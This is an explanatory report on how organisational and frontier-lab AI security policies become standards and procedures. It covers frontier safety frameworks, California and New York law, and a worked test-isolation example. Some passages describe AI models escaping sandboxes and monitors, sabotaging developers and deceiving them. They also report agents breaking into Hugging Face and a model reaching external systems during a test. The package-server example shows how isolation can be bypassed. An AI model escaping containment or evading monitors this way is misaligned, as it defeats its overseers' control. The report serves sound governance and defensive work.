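# How Organisational AI Security Policies Become Standards and Operating Procedures, and Where the Chain Breaks

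## Policies, standards and procedures: what each layer does

An information security policy is a mandatory statement in which an organisation's senior management sets out what people must protect or achieve, and who is accountable for it. Below the policy, standards turn its aims into measurable requirements, and procedures set out the steps by which staff or automated systems meet those requirements. The protection itself comes from the safeguards at the bottom layer, such as an encrypted disk or a locked server room. Government agencies and companies have organised security this way for decades. Organisations that build, test or use artificial intelligence (AI) can do the same, though they have more to protect.

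Much of the vocabulary comes from two bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US agency that writes security guidance for the federal government, and private organisations may use it too. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) co-publishes the ISO/IEC 27000 family of security standards. The two use the terms slightly differently, and usage also varies across NIST's own publications.

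### One vocabulary out of several

"Policy" is the least consistently defined of the three terms. NIST's glossary entry *Policy* lists definitions that range from the principles by which a governing body directs an organisation to the access rules of a single software component. NIST's *Glossary* warns against treating its entries as "official" or "preferred". ISO defines a policy more narrowly, as the "intention and direction of an organization as formally expressed by its top management", according to ComplianceForge's *Policy vs Standard vs Control vs Procedure* (2023), a guide from a vendor of security documents. The original edition of NIST's handbook *An Introduction to Computer Security* used a similar phrase, "senior management's directives".

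The current edition of that handbook, *An Introduction to Information Security* (Nieles, Dempsey and Pillitteri, 2017), uses "policy" more broadly and distinguishes three types. Program policy establishes the security programme and sets out its purpose, scope, responsibilities and compliance rules. Issue-specific policy covers one topic, such as the use of personal devices at work. System-specific policy governs a single system and includes operational rules, for example that only two people may run the program that prints cheques. A rule that precise functions as a standard, even if it is called a policy. From here on, this report counts precise rules for particular systems as standards and uses "policy" only for a mandatory statement by senior management, whether it covers the whole organisation or a single topic.

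A standard is a mandatory, measurable requirement that specifies what satisfies the policy and which systems must comply. Nieles and colleagues say that standards within an organisation are normally compulsory, and give the example of uniform identification badges. ComplianceForge adds that a standard should be objective and quantifiable, like a minimum password length. "Standard" can also mean an external document such as ISO/IEC 27001, which binds an organisation's staff only if a law, a contract or the organisation's management requires compliance.

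A baseline collects such requirements into a minimum set for one class of systems. This report uses that meaning, though NIST's *baseline* entry also covers the state of a system at a given moment and a formally approved version of a configuration. Guidelines are recommendations, used because systems vary and, as Nieles and colleagues note, a uniform rule is not always achievable, appropriate or worth its cost. A procedure lists the steps that a named role or an automated system follows to meet a standard, such as those for opening a new user account and assigning its privileges.

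ISO/IEC 27002:2022, as summarised by ISMS.online, a compliance vendor, defines a control as a measure that modifies or maintains risk. By that definition, a written policy is a control, though the summary adds that a policy can only maintain risk, whereas compliance with it can modify risk. In this report, "control" has the narrower meaning of a safeguard in operation, such as a firewall rule, an approval or a monitor. The control owner is the person or team accountable for whether it works.

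An exception is a recorded, approved and time-limited permission to depart from a standard. ComplianceForge holds that nobody should ask for an exception to a policy, and that each exception to a standard should come with a compensating control. In its example, an organisation can exempt an application that breaks under vulnerability scanning and move it to a separate part of the network instead. ISMS.online's *ISO 27002:2022, Control 5.1*, however, lists procedures for handling exceptions among the things a policy should contain. The two positions are compatible if the policy sets out who may grant exceptions and those exceptions apply only to standards.

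### An ordinary example: encrypting stored data

A company's policy might require that confidential information stay unreadable to unauthorised people wherever the company stores it, and make the head of infrastructure accountable for this. The policy does not specify the steps an administrator must take.

The matching standard is narrower. It requires AES encryption with 256-bit keys on every disk, database and backup that holds confidential information, and the keys must be kept in a separate key-management system. (The exam guide from Dummies also uses AES as its example of a standard.) The baseline for file servers includes this setting alongside others, such as automatic updates. Under the procedure, an administrator who needs new storage picks the encrypted template, assigns a key, checks that encryption is on and attaches the result to the request. The controls are the encryption itself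 and, in a well-run company, an automatic rule that stops anyone from creating unencrypted storage. A guideline might recommend encrypting non-confidential data as well.

An old laboratory computer cannot encrypt its disk, so the head of security grants an exception. The computer can run for six months if it stays disconnected from the network and in a locked room. The head of security records the decision, the reason and the end date.

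### Who owns each layer and how long it lasts

The table shows a typical division of labour. Organisations depart from it, and in a small firm one person may fill several roles.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who approves it | How often it changes | Binding? | Record of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Security leadership, with legal and business staff | Top management; for single topics, a manager with authority over the area | Rarely; at planned reviews or after a major event | Yes | Signed approval, staff acknowledgements, named responsible officers |
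| Standard | Central security team, with engineers | Head of security or equivalent | When threats, technology or law change | Yes, unless an exception applies | Configuration scans, test results, register of exceptions |
| Baseline | Engineers responsible for the type of system | Owner of the underlying standards | With major changes to that type of system | Yes, for that type | Comparison of live settings with the baseline |
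| Guideline | Security team or other specialists | Often the team that wrote it | Whenever the advice improves | No | None needed |
| Procedure | The team that does the work | The process owner | Whenever tools, staff or steps change | Yes | Tickets, logs, completed checklists |

Sources differ on who should sign the policy. Nieles and colleagues expect a management official, typically the senior information security officer, to issue it. SecAware blog's *Topic-specific policy 10/11* (2021) explains that under ISO/IEC 27002:2022, top management approves the main policy, while "appropriate managers" approve those on single topics. The difference matters because, as Nieles and colleagues observe, a policy's reach depends on the reach of the manager's authority. A security officer with no authority over the research department therefore cannot bind it by signature alone.

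The records in the last column also vary in strength as evidence. ISO/IEC 27001, as quoted in O'Reilly's *Organizational Controls*, requires organisations to communicate their policies to relevant staff and to have those staff acknowledge them. A log entry or configuration scan is much better evidence that someone acted on a policy than an acknowledgement, which proves only that they received it.

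NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a large catalogue of safeguards, has organisations set separate review schedules for a policy and its procedures, and put a designated official in charge of both documents. Audit findings, security incidents and changes in the law can each prompt an earlier update. NIST leaves the intervals to the organisation, but FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, once specified them. Cloudaware's *AC-1 Policy and Procedures* reproduces FedRAMP's values for access control, which were at least every three years for the policy, and at least every year and after significant changes for the procedures. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance*, which draws on a 2026 version of NIST's catalogue, no longer includes these values, but they are still a fair indication of how much more often procedures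 are reviewed than policies.

### Why organisations keep the layers apart

The layers are kept separate mainly because they go out of date at different rates. NIST's *security policy* entry includes a definition under which policies answer "what" and "why" but not "how", normally in terms that do not depend on a technology. If the encryption policy above named a particular product, replacing that product would force the company either to seek top management's approval for a technical change or to break its own policy in the meantime. If only the procedure names the product, the infrastructure team can rewrite the steps the same week. Tying procedures to the policy's slow review cycle is the reverse mistake, because it leaves staff with instructions for a tool that no longer exists.

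Separating the layers also gives organisations more choice. Nieles and colleagues note that some organisations issue an overall security manual, which may mix the layers. They consider it often useful for the manual to distinguish policy from implementation, because the organisation can then choose a cheaper way of reaching the same goal. ComplianceForge is more critical of mixed documents and argues that people will not take the time to read them. The company sells separately structured documents, so it has an interest in the claim, but the claim has some merit because a single rule can be hard to find in a long policy.

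Separating the documents also has a drawback. Each division creates a link that somebody has to maintain, and an organisation can produce all the layers without translating each one into the next. NIST warns of this in its catalogue: "Simply restating controls does not constitute an organizational policy or procedure." If the encryption procedure read only "encrypt all confidential data with AES", it would help the administrator no more than the standard alone.

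Technology can close part of the gap by enforcing a rule directly. Nieles and colleagues write that a properly configured system applies a rule consistently, but that a rigid implementation makes legitimate deviations difficult, which often happens when the system's designers did not foresee a circumstance.

### What AI adds to the list

AI changes what the documents have to cover, but the layers need no redesign. Some AI developers also publish a frontier safety framework, a kind of policy that ties safeguards to the capabilities of their models, and it too depends on standards and procedures.

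- Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them has the model, and can run or modify it beyond the developer's control.
- Training data is the text, images, code and other material from which a model learns. It may contain personal or licensed information, and someone who tampers with it can alter the behaviour of the finished model.
- Training environments are the computers and code on which training runs, together with any simulated tasks in which a model practises. They hold unfinished copies of the weights, and a model that acts within a practice task may affect systems outside it.
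- Evaluation sandboxes are isolated computing environments that confine a model during an evaluation, which is a structured test of what the model can do or how it behaves. Here the aim is to keep the model's actions in as much as to keep intruders out.
- Prompts and transcripts are the instructions people give a model and the records of what it produced. They can contain customers' secrets, passwords that someone pasted in, or the details of a dangerous capability that a test brought out.
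- Agents are models that take actions through software tools over many steps. Many hold credentials such as passwords or access keys, and an agent with a credential can do whatever the credential permits, including things that nobody intended when issuing it.

Older security vocabulary fits AI models awkwardly. NIST, in its discussion of access control, separates active entities (users and the processes that act on their behalf) from passive ones such as files and devices. A trained model can be both. Its weights are stored as a file that needs protection from theft, but when the model runs as an agent, they also drive a process that needs limits on what it can access. A company that classifies its models only as valuable files will probably write good rules against theft but none to limit what a running model can access.

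### Three ways a link can fail

Each link in the chain connects one layer to the layer below it: policy to standard, standard to procedure, and procedure to working control. A link can fail in three ways.

Coverage fails when the lower layer leaves out some of the systems, people, data or activities to which the upper layer applies. The encryption policy above applies to confidential information "wherever the company stores it", but the standard lists only disks, databases and backups. If test transcripts pile up in an outside contractor's messaging service, the policy covers them but the standard does not. Such gaps are easy to miss when many systems rely on a safeguard run by one team, which NIST calls a "common control". NIST cautions that a team cannot assume such a control addresses its own risks just because the control's label matches.

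In a failure of design, the lower layer covers the right things, but full compliance with it would still not achieve the aim. For example, if a standard required encryption but had no rules for storing keys, administrators could encrypt every disk and keep each key in an unencrypted file beside the data. They would pass every check, but a thief who copied both the data and the key could read everything.

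The most familiar failure is one of operation, where the lower layer is adequate but people or machines do not follow it. For example, an engineer in a hurry creates storage by hand instead of using the encrypted template, or an update silently switches off the rule that would have blocked this. Carelessness is one cause, but Nieles and colleagues point out that violations are often unintentional and stem from a lack of knowledge or training.

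Financial auditors draw similar lines. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies, defines a deficiency in operation as a properly designed control that does not work as designed, or whose performer lacks the authority or competence to carry it out effectively. O'Reilly's *AU-C 265 Communicating Internal Control Related Matters Identified in an Audit*, which gives the definition from a parallel standard, says a deficiency in design exists when a control is missing or would not meet its objective even if it worked perfectly. For AI, it is worth separating missing controls from badly designed ones, because new kinds of data, tools and test environments can appear faster than anyone updates the scope of a document.

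These failures also need different remedies. More training does not help when no standard covers the system, and applying an ineffective requirement to more systems does not make it work. A year without a known incident does not show that these failures are absent. The PCAOB requires auditors to test a control itself rather than infer that it is effective from the absence of errors in the accounts. Similarly, a company may have had no known breach only because no attacker has tried the unencrypted disk yet.

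## What top-level AI security policies contain and where their content comes from

Two kinds of document sit at the top of the chain. An organisation that buys or uses AI writes an AI security policy for its own staff, or adds a section on AI to its general security policy. A company that trains the most capable models also publishes a frontier safety framework. The content of a security policy depends mainly on what people do with AI and what data they give it, while the content of a frontier safety framework depends mainly on what the model can do.

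### The policy of an ordinary organisation

A hospital group might license a chatbot for office staff, run a purchased model that reads scans, and be testing an agent that resets passwords. Its AI security policy must first define which systems it covers. If "AI" means only products bought as AI, the policy misses an assistant that a supplier has switched on in the group's email software.

The policy then sets out who approves new tools, who is accountable for what the agent does with its credentials, and whom staff should tell if patient data ends up in the wrong place. A typical sentence might be, "Staff may enter patient data only into AI systems that the head of information security has approved." This is a proper policy statement because it includes an aim and an accountable person. A standard then defines what a system needs for approval, such as a limit on how long the supplier keeps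 prompts.

Much of this repeats existing rules on access, suppliers and confidential data. This overlap is a risk because the rules can conflict. For example, a general policy may let staff share internal documents with any contracted supplier while the AI policy forbids it. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, therefore calls for an organisation to identify where its other policies affect its aims for AI.

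### Frontier safety frameworks and the versions in force

OpenAI credits METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with first proposing such frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third company to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the current version. The companies borrow from each other. In footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges parallels with Anthropic's reports on capabilities and safeguards, and says it drew on Meta's criteria for choosing risks. METR (2025) has also released a template with example language and placeholder sections, drawn mainly from a European code of practice.

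The main commitment these policies share is that the developer will apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. Some safeguards limit what users can get from the model. Security protects the model's weights from theft, and the other safeguards depend on it because a stolen copy runs without them.

Three policy versions matter in late 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, dated 17 April. Version 2 of OpenAI's policy dates from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, but the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses its categories and levels, so version 2 appears to remain in force.

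### What triggers stronger security

OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High in any area needs tighter security controls during development, but safeguards against misuse are not required until release. In cybersecurity, High means, for example, that a model can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI worries about this level partly because a model that could also act alone for long periods might get past the sandboxes and monitors the company relies on to manage every other risk.

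The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical capability level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what those would be. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The gap mattered sixteen months later, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in a coming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that it also paused its largest planned reinforcement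 learning run. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described the safeguards it required.

Anthropic has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and the last concerns automated research and development. A model meets the last threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company as a whole also meets it if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic defines as an observed or expected doubling of the rate of progress that plausibly comes from automated research. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If models' effective computing power normally grows 9-fold a year (3-fold from more hardware and 3-fold from better algorithms), at the doubled rate it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

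OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement uses a similar measure of speed but is harder to reach on that measure. It requires either a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months, or a superhuman research agent. Two companies with equally fast research could therefore face different duties.

In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, with some uncertainty. Both can be true, because a company can meet the threshold through its expected pace of progress before any single model does.

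Google DeepMind relies on "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds mitigations. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it also applies mitigations before a model reaches those levels, and version 3.1 of its policy added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

### How much the frameworks specify

Crossing the research threshold in Anthropic's policy does not commit the company to the level of security it recommends for the whole industry. The policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND. Anthropic's own plan contains research projects on unusually strong security and a system for logging and analysing all critical development work. The company argues that a developer which paused alone might let less careful rivals set the pace of development.

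For the two weapons thresholds, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it describes as including "a number of noteworthy security controls". That description is too general for an engineer to implement. A much more useful list, which Anthropic published in October 2024 and called non-binding, includes approval by several people for access to weights, temporary instead of standing permissions, and fake weights as bait for intruders. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports may be a better source on current practice. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has sections on weight security and on sandboxing during training and evaluations.

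OpenAI also keeps the detail out of its main commitments. The *Preparedness Framework* refers to a "High standard" for security and gives examples of controls in an appendix, which is not meant as a definitive list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal purposes published in May 2026, is more concrete, describing encrypted weights, approval by several people, and sandboxed model execution with outgoing connections restricted by default. Specific wording like this makes it easier to recognise when a control has failed, but does not prevent the failure. According to eWeek, OpenAI was tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems within three months, because an unreleased model had reached external systems during an internal cyber test.

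Google DeepMind sets out a mitigation approach for each critical capability level. The outside analysis describes the stricter "Security Level 2+" standard in version 3.1 as an improvement.

### Who may amend a framework or depart from it

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors. Anthropic publishes each new version by the date it takes effect, with a log of what changed.

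OpenAI's process gives one person more authority. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee decides. The same person appoints the group's members, makes the final decision on each release and may accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process for the legal framework, and material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited.

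*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's new governance section thin and finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. ConductAtlas, a site that summarises company policies, reports that a corporate governance body must approve the argument for a model's safety before general release. That requirement applies to model releases, not to changes in the framework's rules.

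An ordinary security policy usually names someone who can grant exceptions to the standards below it. Anthropic's policy has no procedure for approving exceptions in advance. If the company's practice departs from the mitigations in a Risk Report, it commits to tracking the change and reporting it publicly afterwards, generally in the next Risk Report three to six months later. OpenAI's framework allows one kind of departure. The company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but it must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

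A company can also change a rule after repeatedly departing from it. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter deadline had led to rushed testing. That argument is reasonable, and the late evaluations would also have been on time under the new interval.

### Outside sources and the layer they reach

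Organisations take much of the wording of their AI security policies from outside documents. Some of these documents help senior managers write a policy, while others contain measurable requirements. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance on AI risks of all kinds. Its Cyber AI Profile, issued as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. ISO/IEC 27001 covers the management of information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI. The AI Controls Matrix, from the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, is a catalogue of more than 200 control objectives. RAND's security levels, published in 2024, rank security by the attackers it should withstand, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a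 voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

| Source | Layer it reaches | One requirement or recommendation, in paraphrase | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Policy | Evaluate and document the security and resilience of AI systems | Which tests to run and what result is good enough |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Between policy and standard | Keep inventories of software, services and systems, including AI | What counts as an AI system and how much detail to record |
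| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policy | Document a policy for developing or using AI | Nearly all of the policy's content |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Policy and the choice of standards | List the necessary security controls and justify leaving out any in the standard's annex | How much risk to tolerate, and so which controls it needs |
| AI Controls Matrix | Standard | Apply least privilege to system access | Which permissions each role or agent needs |
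| RAND's security levels | Standard | Keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems with restricted access | Which level to aim for and how many systems are "a few" |
| EU Code of Practice | Policy, with objectives for standards | Set a security goal that names the attackers to withstand, including insiders | Which other attackers to name and which measures to use |

None of these documents can supply the procedures, because those depend on an organisation's own tools and staff. A reference to one of them also establishes little about how an organisation protects itself. OpenAI describes its security programme as aligned with ISO/IEC 27001, which indicates that it manages security systematically. But a bank and an AI developer can meet that standard with quite different controls, and neither has to defend against a foreign intelligence service unless it decides, after assessing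 its own risks, that it should.

### What California and New York require

Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. They have since served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains models using more than a set amount of computing power must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer may weaken its protections, but if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

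When a company is legally bound to keep a promise, it has reason to choose carefully which document contains it. Anthropic states in its policy that it handles statutory requirements such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach, including practices that exceed legal requirements, but names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California's law. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A promise that appears only in the voluntary *Preparedness Framework* may be harder to enforce under SB 53.

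The smaller figures come from the statute, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The duty to report incidents is wider than this definition, although summaries sometimes treat the definition as the reporting threshold. Developers must also report the theft of weights or a loss of control if either leads to any death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Reports are normally due within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

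New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and amended in early 2026 to follow California's law closely. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and it defines catastrophic risk the same way. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours.

### Narrowing a commitment: Anthropic and insiders

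In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The ASL-3 Security Standard defined which attackers the company's security had to withstand. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but version 2.2 of the policy, effective on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence. Eight days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, applying its ASL-3 protections for the first time.

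Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried that many people would gain access to an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests) was a more likely cause than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so in its view employees added little to the risk. The other trigger for ASL-3 was a model able to automate junior research work. For that trigger, Anthropic expected the danger to come from the model sabotaging the company from within, which it could do without being stolen.

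A developer that shortens its list of attackers just before a standard applies can meet the standard without becoming any safer. Anthropic's explanation does not fully answer this objection to the timing. The company cites no new evidence about insiders, and it had already considered which attackers to include when it revised the standard in October 2024. The argument about numbers is also weaker than it looks, because one employee who leaks the weights can give an unguarded model to any number of people. However, the amendment changed the test that Anthropic's controls had to pass, but it did not necessarily remove any of them. The controls planned in 2024 included an insider-threat programme and multi-person approval for access to weights, and the company may have kept them all.

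Anthropic described the amendment as a minor revision to a footnote. The February 2026 rewrite went much further, replacing the general commitment with the split between company plans and industry recommendations. The current version covers insiders again, recommending security that holds even against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. But this is an industry-wide recommendation that Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

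## How a policy sentence becomes a standard and then a procedure

Suppose an AI developer's policy contains the sentence "Models with reduced safeguards must be tested in isolation." Testers commonly run a version of a model without some of the public release's protections to find out what the model can do at its most dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, calls for tests on a version that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds. An engineer cannot configure a firewall from the policy sentence alone, so somebody has to turn it into more specific instructions.

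### From the sentence to the safeguard

The translation starts with the obligation, meaning who must do what. The example sentence doesn't specify who must act, and it can be read two ways. It could require the company to test every reduced-safeguard model, or only to use isolation when it does test one. The company chooses the second reading and requires whoever tests such a model to do so in isolation.

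Some policy sentences contain no obligation that anyone could check. At the High level for cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires certain safeguards, but it also lists "contribute towards improved cyberdefense policies", and it is hard to imagine evidence that the company had failed to do so. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed the framework and reached the conclusion stated in their paper's title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

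The company must next decide which models and people the rule covers. A model trained never to refuse clearly has reduced safeguards, and so do the public model with its output filter switched off and an early copy that has not yet had safety training. The company applies the rule to all three. It also applies the rule to contractors, and to an engineer who loads such a model for ten minutes to fix a bug.

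The company then names the threat, because isolation that protects against one threat may not protect against another. An outsider might try to steal the unguarded model, which calls for limits on who can copy the weights. The model might also attack systems outside the test, which those limits would not prevent. The company is mainly worried about the model's own actions, so its standard has to limit what the running model can reach.

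That limit has to be measurable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards published in November 2026, contains a good example. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI has a mechanism for research workloads that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Anyone with a clock and permission to give the instruction can check this. The same report describes training in environments with no internet connection, which is harder to check because it depends on which indirect routes count as a connection.

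The standard also needs an owner who can act when the control fails. The company chooses its head of evaluation infrastructure, who can change the firewall and stop a test.

Staff then write the procedure, and each step needs a trigger, an actor, a time limit and a record. An instruction such as "Check the environment regularly" has none of these. Finally, engineers build the technical control and a test of it. They test a firewall by trying to connect from inside the environment, because its settings show what an engineer intended, which may not match what the firewall does.

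### The example written out

The company's standard reads:

> Anyone, including contractors, who tests a reduced-safeguard model must run it in an isolated environment. The environment must have no direct internet connection and must hold no passwords or keys for other company systems. It must pass an isolation check in the 24 hours before each test. The head of evaluation infrastructure is responsible for this standard.

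The procedure has six steps:

1. At least one working day before a test, the test lead files a request that names the model and the safeguards it lacks.
2. On the day of the test, the platform engineer on duty builds the environment from the approved template and notes the time on the request.
3. Before the test starts, the engineer runs the isolation check, a script that tries to open five public websites from inside the environment and saves the results.
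4. If any site opens, the engineer cancels the test and tells the head of evaluation infrastructure within 15 minutes.
5. If none opens, the engineer approves the request, and the launch system loads the model.
6. Within four hours of the end of the test, the engineer deletes the environment and attaches the logs to the request.

The protection comes from two controls. A firewall rule blocks connections from test environments to the internet, and the launch system does not load a reduced-safeguard model unless the environment has passed the check in the last 24 hours.

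The record of one test looks like this:

> Test 0412. Model: coding model without refusal training. Build: 09:10, approved template. Isolation check: 09:40, five attempts, no connection. Approval: 09:45, platform engineer on duty. End of test: 14:30. Deletion: 17:05.

### One undefined word

The model in test 0412 needs software libraries to do its tasks, so the approved template lets it contact the company's package server. This internal machine stores copies of public software and fetches anything missing from the internet. The model can use the server to bring in material from the internet, and may also be able to send its own traffic out if it finds a flaw in the server's software.

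Nobody has broken a rule. The environment has no direct internet connection, as the standard requires. The engineer followed all six steps, the firewall blocked all five websites, and every entry in the record is true. This is a failure of design, as defined earlier. A package server was also involved in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The trouble began when the standard repeated the policy's word "isolated" without defining it. Senior management may have meant that nothing could get out. A network engineer could reasonably take it to mean "no internet access", and a tester might think of an environment separate from the company's live products. The isolation check then implemented the network engineer's meaning in code.

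A better standard would define isolation: "Isolation means that no program in the environment can exchange data with any system outside it, directly or through another machine, except over connections that the owner has listed and tested." Under this definition, the engineer would copy the necessary packages into the environment before the test and then close the connection. The isolation check would try to reach internal services as well as public websites, and to get out through any connection that remains open.

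### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An unclear clause in a policy caused a public dispute in February 2026. On 5 February, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for its new coding model. OpenAI treated the model as its first with High capability in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the *Preparedness Framework* requires at the High level. These safeguards protect against misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging research. If the group was right, OpenAI may also have broken SB 53, the California law that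 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and could face millions of dollars in fines.

The disputed text is in a table in the framework. For High cybersecurity capability, an entry in the safeguards column calls for High-standard protection "against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment", without mentioning the model's autonomy. The neighbouring column describes the risk, and there the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" introduce the danger of a model getting past sandboxes and monitors. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

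OpenAI replied that the condition in the risk column also limits when the safeguards are required. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability and long-range autonomy occur together. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts had confirmed this. The spokesperson was "confident" that the company complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

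Read literally, the entry supports the Midas Project's reading, because its only condition is large-scale internal deployment. It therefore concerns use inside OpenAI, although the public argument was mostly about the release. OpenAI's reading is still a plausible account of the intended meaning, since the framework describes its safeguards as specific to risks, and this risk depends on autonomy. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already expressed doubt on this point, listing misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability but adding "probably".

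The choice between the readings may matter less than it seems. The framework's appendix allows OpenAI to meet the misalignment requirement through any of several claims, if they cover all the plausible routes to harm. One of those claims is that the model cannot act autonomously. OpenAI could therefore rely on a lack of autonomy on either reading, but it needed good evidence that the model lacked it.

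That evidence was weak. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. Elsewhere in the card, it took the model's results in simulated attacks as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre had observed the model making progress on hard cyber tasks for tens of hours. OpenAI monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment.

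California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI promised to clarify the framework in future versions, but the 2025 text still appeared to be in force in November. Clearer wording will not settle such cases if a safeguard depends on a condition the company cannot measure.

### Tracing in both directions

A traceability table links each policy sentence to the standards, procedures, controls and evidence that follow from it. For the first version of the isolation documents, part of it would look like this:

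| Policy | Standard | Procedure | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test reduced-safeguard models in isolation | No direct internet connection | Steps 2 to 5 | Firewall rule; launch system | Results of the isolation check |
| Test reduced-safeguard models in isolation | No passwords or keys for other systems | None | None | None |
| None | None | None | Firewall rule that permits the package server | Log of firewall changes |

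Reading from left to right reveals requirements that nobody carries out. The standard bans passwords and keys, but no step in the procedure checks for them. An auditor who started with the completed records would probably miss this gap, because the records contain only what the procedure requires.

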